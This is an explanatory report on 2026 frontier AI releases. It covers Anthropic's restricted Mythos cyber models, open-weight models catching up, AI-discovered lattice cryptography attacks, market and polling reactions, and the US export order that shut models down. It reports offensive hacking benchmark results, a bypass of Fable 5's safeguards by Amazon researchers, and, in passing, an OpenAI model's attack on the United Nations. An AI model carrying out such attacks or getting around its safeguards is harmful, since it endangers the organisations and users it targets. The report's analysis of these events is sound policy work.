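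Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. A week earlier, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Anthropic's blunter solution, which was to have an older model, Opus 4.8, answer certain requests about cybersecurity or biology. Axios reported that existing Mythos users got the same underlying model with fewer blocks, under the name Mythos 5. The public could now use a Mythos-class model for most things, but not for the skill that had made Anthropic hold the first one back.

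In that narrower sense, the restriction has never ended. In October Anthropic opened a three-tier scheme through which security teams can apply for models with fewer blocks, and moved the Glasswing members into it. Anthropic still limits *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted organisations, according to its product page. OpenAI also gives only approved users access to specialised models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber for security work and GPT-Rosalind for biology.

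None of these arrangements affects open-weight models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025. The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, so it had caught up with models released in February but not yet with those released in April.

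If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November. The British testers warned against assuming this, because the jump in April was unusually large and open developers might take longer to match it. Later events suggest the estimate was about right, or slightly pessimistic for the defenders at first.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 16 July, with its weights due by 27 July. British and American government testers tried it while Moonshot was still hosting it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it finished "The Last Ones" once in 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. On a set of 41 known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, the most serious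 outcome, whereas the leading models did so on about half. An attacker with Kimi K3's weights had a noticeably weaker model than Mythos Preview, but could run it in private and try as often as the budget allowed.

By early November the gap between open and restricted models looked smaller. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an article on the Russian technology site the-geek.ru, reported tests by the evaluation company Vals on simulated company networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, and Daybreak, a cyber model that OpenAI gives only to trusted partners, completed 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. Vals used its own networks, so its percentages can't be compared with the British results. But DeepSeek's model came close to Daybreak, which is newer than April's Mythos Preview,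 so it has probably reached Mythos Preview's level, at least at this kind of task.

| Event | Date | Weeks after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders reportedly get into Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, which matches the first Mythos Preview result on the simulated network | Late April | About 2 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, with cyber requests blocked | 9 June | 9 |
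| Weights due for Kimi K3, which sometimes finishes the same network | 27 July | About 16 |
| Open DeepSeek model scores close to OpenAI's restricted Daybreak | Early November | About 30 |

For a defender, the last two rows matter most, because they mark when an attacker could start working without a company watching. By that measure, the first partners had 16 to 30 weeks, plus the few weeks before 7 April when many of them already had the model. The organisations that joined on 2 June, which included suppliers of power, water and health care, had eight weeks at most before the Kimi K3 weights were due. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Nearly all of them got no head start, except indirectly when a supplier sent them a patch.

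Anthropic's own forecast was a bit optimistic. In late May and early June, it expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, since it covered many companies, but OpenAI was already close when Anthropic made it, and DeepSeek seems to have needed about five months.

A head start also applies to only one level of capability, and models keep improving. On 1 December UK AISI published results from a harder test network, Zero Energy, which had modern protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run by the newer Astra model at $168. The testers had switched off the models'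 safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, a bank that had spent the summer fixing every vulnerability Mythos Preview could find would now have to search again with a more capable model.

### Was it a marketing exercise?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell gets a lot of free publicity. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move". He thinks the press repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically until everyone believed, wrongly in his view, that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found it suspicious that the data showed so many discoveries and so few patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details.

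Decent evidence supports his view about finding flaws, including Epoch AI's findings about earlier models. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Of the five reports about the file-transfer program curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and only one was a security flaw.

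The model also overrated the severity of its findings, and this became clearer as more people checked. At the launch, Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. By late May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for 62%. Garrity later compared ratings for findings where the ledger listed both the model's rating and the maintainer's. The model had put 91.5% of these in the top two grades, while the maintainers had put 51.3% there. The samples differ, but they all suggest discounting Anthropic's headline totals. Roughly halving them would still leave about 3,000 serious flaws in the open-source projects alone.

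Schneier's argument is much weaker for exploits, where Anthropic saw most of the danger. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two university-led benchmarks. One, ExploitBench, uses the 41 browser-engine flaws on which the government testers later tried Kimi K3. Every model could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview also used 21 of them to run its own code, which no other model in the standard set-up managed with any. On the second benchmark, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview completed 157 of 898 tasks by the intended route, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic staff ran the Claude models on both benchmarks, so the results call for some caution, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts. ExploitGym's main test also turned off several protections that real software has.

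UK AISI, a British government body with no product to sell, also found a real improvement. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. On the simulated network, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute's networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could confirm that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems, but could not say whether an attack on a well-defended system would succeed.

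Anthropic probably benefited commercially from withholding the model, and the usage credits introduced it to some of the world's largest software buyers. But the company could still have had a good reason to withhold it. The independent tests support the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at attacking computer systems in April 2026, but not the impression, common in the coverage, that it was the only model worth worrying about, since GPT-5.5 was on general sale by the end of that month.

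Schneier's complaint about trust is harder to answer. Outsiders can check patched flaws, and hashes once Anthropic publishes the documents behind them, but not the thousands of findings still waiting for review. Publishing those findings would help attackers. Any restricted release of a hacking model will have this problem until the flaws are fixed.

### A discovery that nobody can withdraw

Anthropic's next alarming disclosure came on 30 November 2026, when it published four papers of mathematics that an internal Claude model had produced about lattice cryptography. This is a family of encryption methods whose security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Governments and companies are moving to it because a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today. The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery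 is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. A computer program had checked the proofs, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic's assurance that they were correct.

The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about specially structured lattices in "quasi-polynomial" time. The term describes how the work grows as the problem gets bigger. Take a problem of size 1,000. An algorithm whose work grows as the cube of the size needs a billion steps, which is easy. If the work doubles with every unit of size, the algorithm needs about 10^301 steps, which is hopeless for any computer. Quasi-polynomial growth lies in between. One example is the size raised to the power of its own logarithm, which comes to about 10^30 steps here. That is still far out of reach, but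 enormously less than 10^301, and cryptographers had relied on such problems being much closer to the hopeless end. (The example shows the type of growth and is not an estimate for the actual attack.)

A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging secret keys and for digital signatures. The panel expects people to improve the attack but still advised everyone to continue moving to the new methods. NIST, which issues the standards, announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

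The same week, US officials urged organisations to switch faster because of other, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these were separate from Anthropic's papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they have not said publicly what the discoveries are, so outsiders cannot judge how urgent the switch is.

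Withholding a result like this can work, but only until somebody discloses it or finds it again. Once the proof is published, the developer can't withdraw it. Thousands of people may have copied it by the evening, and a mathematician who has understood the main idea can rebuild the rest without a copy. Even if the developer deleted the model that found the proof, the attack would work just as well, because nobody needs a frontier model to use it. By contrast, Anthropic could have withdrawn Mythos Preview on any day in April by refusing requests to its servers, and anyone who lost access would have lost the ability to search for the next flaw.

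Keeping the details of a weakness secret gives only partial protection. Researchers spend much of their effort on ideas that lead nowhere, so learning that the weakness exists tells them where to look. The officials who urged organisations to replace their encryption sooner revealed a little of this information. They could hardly have avoided it, because few organisations will make that change without a reason.

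Replacing an encryption method also takes longer than fixing a browser bug. Mozilla could fix a bug in Firefox and send the new version to its users within weeks, but a new encryption method has to be added to browsers, bank cards, phones and industrial equipment, often in a particular order so that old and new devices can still communicate. A head start of 16 or even 30 weeks, which was enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of bugs, would cover only a small part of that work. Nor can a patch protect messages that a spy has already recorded, because a spy who breaks the old method in five years can read whatever they stored today.

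## How do the press, markets and the public react?

Share prices can move within hours of a sudden reveal. Public opinion hardly changes, judging by the one good pair of polls from 2026, and most people keep using AI whatever they think of it. Press coverage depends heavily on the kind of story a reveal offers. Coverage of DeepSeek's R1 focused on money and China, coverage of Claude Mythos Preview on danger, and coverage of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof on a quarrel.

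### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. American AI shares rallied two days later, after President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. By the following Monday, DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and investors sold. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, fell just under 17%, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, more than double the previous one-day record for any company on Wall Street. An index of chip makers fell 9.2%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 3.1%. Microsoft, which is mostly a buyer of AI chips, fell only 2.1%.

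Investors reasoned that if a good model could be made cheaply, AI companies would need fewer chips, power stations and data centres. Early coverage was about this prospect and about American pride. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) appeared while the market was still open, and the next day the magazine wrote that R1 had undermined the perceived dominance of American firms.

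The worry about chips proved wrong, at least for the next year. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure that year. R1 had already been public for a week when share prices fell, so investors seem to have reacted more to the download chart than to the model.

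### Mythos Preview

The first week's coverage of Mythos Preview was about what could go wrong. Semafor's *Fed, Treasury summon Wall Street chiefs over AI fears* (2026) reported on 10 April that the heads of the US Treasury and Federal Reserve had called an emergency meeting with bank leaders. Later that month, GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) described "shockwaves" around the world and a possible threat to banks and hospitals.

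Shares in security companies fell after the leak about Claude Mythos in March and rose after Anthropic announced the model in April. CrowdStrike lost 7% in a day and Palo Alto Networks 6% after the leak, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. When Anthropic named both companies as launch partners, CrowdStrike gained 6.2% and Palo Alto nearly 5%. Investors presumably thought at first that the model could replace security companies, and later that it would bring them customers.

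Investors didn't settle on the second view immediately. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that shares fell again after the announcement. But both companies' shares had risen more than 70% by the end of May, if *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector* is right. These price movements are weak evidence of how dangerous the model was, because a security company can profit when break-ins increase.

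### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For roughly 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an internal AI system had proved that it can. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex then spirals inward and stretches, its core shrinking as it spins faster, until the equations give an infinite speed after a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and only one of the others had been solved by then.

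OpenAI had started a week earlier, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company had a new model attempt all six remaining problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said. Up to 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. The company then spent 17 hours checking the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every logical step.

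Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) led with the mathematics. Many other outlets put the fight over credit in the headline, as in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* took its title from a remark that one of the parties says he heard in a meeting. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone in the history of mathematics and raised questions about authorship and access to research tools.

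The proof appears not to have affected the stock market. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.58% that day, and its software companies fell 1.4%. The Business Times' *S&P 500 falls as AI worries hit software makers* (2026) attributed the falls to oil prices, interest rates and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released the week before. The model behind the proof was considerably more capable than Astra, but nobody could buy it, whereas Astra was already competing with companies such as Salesforce.

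### What investors and reporters lose interest in

Share prices reacted more to a warning than to the proof. On Monday 14 September, after the leaders of several AI companies had called for slower development, an index of chip makers fell 6% during trading, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2%. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) quotes an analyst who asked who would pay for all the infrastructure if the race slowed. So investors were worried about lost spending. The fall shouldn't be read as their estimate of the danger to humanity, because nobody could collect on a correct bet on extinction.

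The wider market had lost little by the close, with the Nasdaq down 0.6% and the S&P 500 down 0.5%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026). A week later the Nasdaq reached a record, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and Treasury yields retreat*.

Any explanation of a single day's trading deserves some suspicion. When American shares fell again on 28 September, *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) attributed the fall to both the war with Iran and an OpenAI model's attack on the United Nations, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The link to AI news is most convincing in the DeepSeek case, because chip makers' shares fell about three times as far as the Nasdaq as a whole.

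Nobody seems to have counted the coverage of all three reveals, so we can say only roughly how long attention lasted. Mythos Preview stayed in the news for at least two months, mainly because outsiders gained access to it, Anthropic added partners, and Anthropic then released a public model of the same class. AI enthusiasts lost interest in the proof faster. ChatSlide's *OpenAI Cracked Navier-Stokes. Next Target* (2026), admittedly a company's blog post, puts the time before researchers on X moved on to the next big problem at about 18 hours. Mathematicians stayed interested, and in November Terence Tao, one of the best known, wrote about a new proof in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force.

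### Warning or hype?

People can argue for months over whether an announcement like Anthropic's is a warning or a sales pitch, because hardly any of them can run the model. In late April, GZERO Media said it was still unclear whether Mythos Preview was as important as some believed, because so few people had seen it. Even CISA, the American agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, had no access. The British government's tests helped, but most people had to rely on either the testers or their own feelings about Anthropic.

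A true warning can also be good for business, so a company's sincerity is easier to judge by what it gives up. In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, citing safety. Forgoing a share sale is stronger evidence of sincerity than publishing an essay, although a company may have other reasons to wait.

It also helps if outsiders can check the claim. Anyone could download R1 and see how good it was, though they couldn't confirm how much it had cost to make. The Navier–Stokes proof could be checked more fully. OpenAI published the Lean version, which other people could check on their own computers, so there was little of the usual argument about whether the company was exaggerating. People argued instead about where the ideas had come from, which Lean cannot check.

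Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* notes that they reported their own advance the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster had already written privately to someone at OpenAI, who replied that any details would be useful "to avoid competing here" and offered computing power.

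On 6 September, in calls that did not include Alpöge, OpenAI told Buckmaster that its model had a proof. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, suggested two ways of sharing the credit, both leaving out Alpöge. Buckmaster refused and said he would publish an account of the conversation if OpenAI went ahead. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck then asked why he would ruin his career. Gizmodo reports that Bubeck replied publicly that he could not regard Alpöge as an independent academic after learning that the pair had used Anthropic's models.

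Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained drafts of their work. He says OpenAI replied that the model had not looked up user data, then did not answer when he asked again about training. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it. It called it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but conceded that it could not rule this out. It has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced this model. Altman wrote that the two approaches looked different.

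OpenAI may well be right, but an outsider would need the training data and internal logs to be sure, and OpenAI holds both. The company admits that it began the effort after hearing a rumour that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, because it was curious whether its own could. Even if OpenAI saw none of the pair's work, it had learned from the rumour that such problems might now be worth millions of dollars of computing.

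### What Americans tell pollsters

The Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed Americans about AI before and after the Mythos announcement, and released the results in March and September under the same title, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) reports one that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the most recent poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

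| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Mid-March 2026, 1,397 adults | AI's effect on day-to-day life | 55% more harm than good |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico / Public First | 13 to 15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
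| Quinnipiac | 24 to 27 September, 1,202 adults | Future AI as a threat to human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October, US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, while only 27% of voters polled by The Argument thought extinction likely. Both can be true, because people can reasonably worry about something they consider unlikely. YouGov asked two similarly worded questions about the pace of AI three weeks apart. In early May, 71% of Americans thought it was too fast. Around 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought so, which means the overall figure must have dropped. A newspaper could have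 built a story on that change, but it may be due only to wording and chance.

No pollster seems to have measured the effect of any of the three reveals on opinion by asking the same question in the days before and after it. The closest available evidence is Quinnipiac's question about AI's effect on day-to-day life. In March, before the leak, 55% expected more harm than good, compared with 53% in late September. The margin of error on a difference between two samples of this size is nearly five points, so there is no sign of any change. Mythos Preview, the government order against Anthropic's models, the Hugging Face break-in, the Navier–Stokes proof and the executives' warnings all came between the two polls.

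Opinion might have jumped in April and settled again by September. People might also have become more afraid of catastrophe without expecting AI to hurt them personally, which this question doesn't measure. Still, the same measure had risen 11 points in the year before Mythos Preview, when no developer gave a comparable warning, so opinion seems to have soured gradually rather than suddenly.

In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys, and in every one more Americans were negative than positive about AI. American opinion is a poor guide to world opinion, though. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

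Americans also want things that are hard to combine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 adults on 16 to 18 September. Most wanted AI development to slow down, very few wanted it to stop, and most thought the United States should develop it faster than China. In Politico's poll, which asked a blunter question, 48% supported a pause and 31% opposed one.

### What they do

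People used AI more even as their opinion of it worsened. During the DeepSeek scare, the public's most visible reaction was to download the app. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share never using it fell from 51% to 38%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* puts the share who have tried at least one major AI tool at 72%, up from 50% in November 2024, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring or parole.

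Few people base their vote on AI either. Only 6% of voters polled by The Argument named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of the whole sample thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. People oppose data centres for much more practical reasons. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed having one built in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water and noise, and the Los Angeles Times reports that data centres featured prominently in major midterm races. In 2026, local data centres seem to have caused more public anger about AI than the news of Mythos Preview did.

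There are no good figures on how many people changed their passwords, updated their phones or moved money to protect themselves after hearing about Mythos Preview. Such figures would be useful, and a survey to collect them would be cheap.

### Would people panic?

Research on disasters gives little support to the fear of mass panic, which officials have long held and players in crisis exercises share. From the 1950s onwards, the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli studied how people behave in fires, floods and explosions, and concluded that panicked flight was rare. John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher found much the same when they collected accounts from survivors of the 2005 London bombings. Strangers in dark, smoky tunnels mostly helped each other and rarely behaved selfishly.

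People sometimes react more strongly than officials intend. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. Around 144,000 people left, though the advice did not cover most of them. They had heard confused and contradictory statements for two days, so leaving was not irrational, and they did so in an orderly way.

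An AI emergency would differ from these cases because almost nobody can see for themselves that a model is dangerous. People in a burning building can see the smoke, but in an AI emergency nearly everyone would have to take somebody's word for the danger. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the executives of AI companies. If the first warning comes from a developer, too little reaction seems a bigger risk than too much.

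Threats to people's money are the exception. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion, many of them from their phones, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Most of the deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so each customer had good reason to hurry. A credible report that an AI model could empty bank accounts might start the same kind of run even if nobody panicked.

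## What can a government do in the first hours and weeks?

The US government first responded to Claude Mythos Preview by warning the banks. Two months later it forced Anthropic to switch off two newer models, and every user worldwide lost access within hours. A government can therefore stop the use of a hosted model quickly if the developer obeys, though several lawyers doubt that the law used for this shutdown authorized it. The US government was much slower to give its own cyber defenders access to a restricted model.

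### A warning to the banks

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew what Mythos and similar models might do, and that they were taking precautions.

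Officials could arrange the meeting with bank executives at short notice because many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry gathering. It also helped that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. If the capability had come to light through a leak or a break-in, the officials might have known little more than the bankers.

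A government can issue a warning like this without legal authority, but nobody has to obey it. Powell's presence gave it weight, because the Federal Reserve supervises banks. Some people familiar with the meeting took his attendance to mean that officials were worried about the whole financial system, not just continuing the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. But a bank that took the warning seriously still needed a tool to search its software for flaws. JPMorganChase, whose chief executive, Jamie Dimon, could not attend, was the only bank that Anthropic had named as a launch partner.

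Three days later Kevin Hassett, who heads the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox News that the government's precautions included Anthropic agreeing to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the delay as its own decision. Both accounts may be true, but Hassett's remark was an early sign that the White House thought it should have some say in the release date.

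### Which agencies could use the model

Officials also wanted Mythos Preview for the government, even though the government was fighting Anthropic in court. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after Anthropic refused contract terms allowing the Pentagon to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that even officials who disliked Anthropic accepted that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands.

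On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By then the court case had put Trump's order on hold. According to Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the company's dealings with other agencies. One Trump adviser said the purpose was to hear Amodei out and start planning a way forward. Another official complained that Anthropic was using its "Mythos cyber weapon" to win friends in the government. Both sides called the meeting productive but announced no agreement on access.

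Some agencies already had the model. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that the NSA was using it, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a security risk. CAISI was reportedly testing it, and the Treasury was negotiating access. But CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, had received only a briefing. It had also lost more than a third of its staff under the second Trump administration.

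The rest of the civilian government got mixed messages. On 14 April the federal chief information officer told Cabinet departments that his office was setting up protections so they could begin using Mythos. His email gave no timetable, according to a Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald. An official then said the office was not giving agencies access to anything (Nextgov/FCW, *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*, 2026). Federal technology leaders complained of near-complete silence from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that was supposed to coordinate the matter. In early May Anthropic held its own briefings for them, Defense One (2026) reported.

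CISA got full access in about the second week of June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). That was about nine weeks after the announcement and around the time the public got Claude Fable 5. The White House still had not given the agency clear instructions for using the model. For about two months, the NSA had a tool for finding software flaws that CISA did not. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to Anthropic, the White House or CISA's staff cuts.

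### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

But Amazon researchers found a way around some of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent and other officials, according to Gizmodo. Officials had reason to take the report seriously because Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei resisted.

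At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence before any "foreign person", anywhere, could use either model. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
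| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide within hours |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 18 June | Four members of the House of Representatives send Commerce 12 questions |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues the government over the order |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order |
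| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, and Mythos 5 for approved US organisations only |

The public had access to Fable 5 for three days, then lost it for 19 days. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed in service. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview, the model that had caused the alarm in April, could still use it.

The order worked this fast because Anthropic controlled the servers and chose to obey. The company had strong reasons to comply, since an individual who wilfully violates the export-control statute can face up to 20 years in prison. The government could not have used such an order to recall a model whose weights were already public.

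### What Commerce actually ordered

An export licence requirement means that a company must apply to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before sending a controlled product to a foreign buyer. BIS can approve the export, refuse it or attach conditions. The company can't go ahead until BIS decides, so for a service that people use every minute, a sudden licence requirement has the same effect as a formal ban.

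BIS usually imposes a licence requirement by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic's "is informed" letter covered every foreign national in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

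The letter also applied to people inside the United States, under the "deemed export" rule. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled design files to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as sending the files to India. The rule makes sense for blueprints, since the engineer can remember them, copy them or take them home. The rule does not cover American citizens or lawful permanent residents, wherever they were born.

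It is much less clear that someone who types a question into Fable 5 has received an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might want to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the running model.

The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a rule about weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees and could lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Dangerous answers might also qualify, because the regulations cover information needed to develop certain controlled items, which arguably include tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking those answers, but to justify cutting foreigners off from the whole model, including its help with essays and spreadsheets, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters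 couldn't be trusted to stop dangerous answers.

After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that Commerce had put the requirement on the models themselves. The essay gives reasons to doubt that this was lawful as applied to users inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but doesn't see the weights, design or source code.

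Commerce might reply that users can extract a model's abilities from its answers by distillation, without seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay's counterargument is a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule leaves object code out. If the possibility of slow, difficult reconstruction doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answers one.

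Two further details make the order look improvised. The regulation Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order also applied to Britons and Canadians. And in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that not everyone agreed the power already existed.

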